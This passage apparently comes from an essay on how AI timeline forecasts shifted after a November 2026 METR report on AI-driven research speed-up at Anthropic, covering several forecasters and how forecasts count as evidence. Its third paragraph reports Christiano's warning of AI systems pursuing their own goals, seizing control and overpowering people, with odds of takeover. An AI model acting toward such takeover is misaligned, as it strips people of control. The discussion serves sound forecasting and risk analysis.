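METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed many forecasts at once. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent in even the team's most aggressive forecast. The whole team now expects an AI that could replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

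Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he says he now expects it by 2030 and perhaps as early as next year. Tom Davidson of Forethought admitted that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised. Croxton (2026) reported to defence readers in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a year.

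Christiano gave the starkest warning. He helped invent the method of training AI on human judgements, and he had recently joined OpenAI's board. He began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. He also said that, without any slowdown, there was a one in three chance that AI would be able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the chance of an actual takeover next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

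Christiano had argued for years, against Yudkowsky, that AI would advance gradually and give more warning, so he cannot be dismissed as a longtime believer in sudden leaps. Still, these revisions are not fully independent evidence, because most of them rely on the same METR report and its very uncertain estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are now overreacting and others are only catching up with what they should have noticed months ago. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

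Forecasts have also swung before. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how they shortened in early 2025, when the first reasoning models came out, and lengthened again later that year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin says his episode explaining the longer forecasts may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because forecasts shortened again just after he made it.

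### What a successful forecast is evidence for

Yudkowsky had given the olympiad result about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted their views of AI progress equally should therefore have come to trust Yudkowsky's about twice as much as Christiano's. By the same rough reasoning, trust in the experts relative to the superforecasters should have risen by a factor of nearly four.

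But this only works where the two sides gave different odds. Hawkins and Good both expected machines to surpass people, but Good expected runaway self-improvement to follow and Hawkins expected that it never would. A gold medal, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a perfect FrontierMath score fits both views equally well. Such results count heavily against people who thought machines would not get this far, but hardly at all against people who doubt only the self-improvement loop.

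The speed-up at Anthropic is different because it concerns the loop directly. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the speed-up as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because that would require a self-sustaining loop.

Forecasts from a debate at the end of November should test the two views sooner. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, and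 his median date for full automation is 2040. If AI can do what Erdil expects by the end of 2027 but does not surpass the best human experts, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the explosion's date, even though AI will have made remarkable progress.
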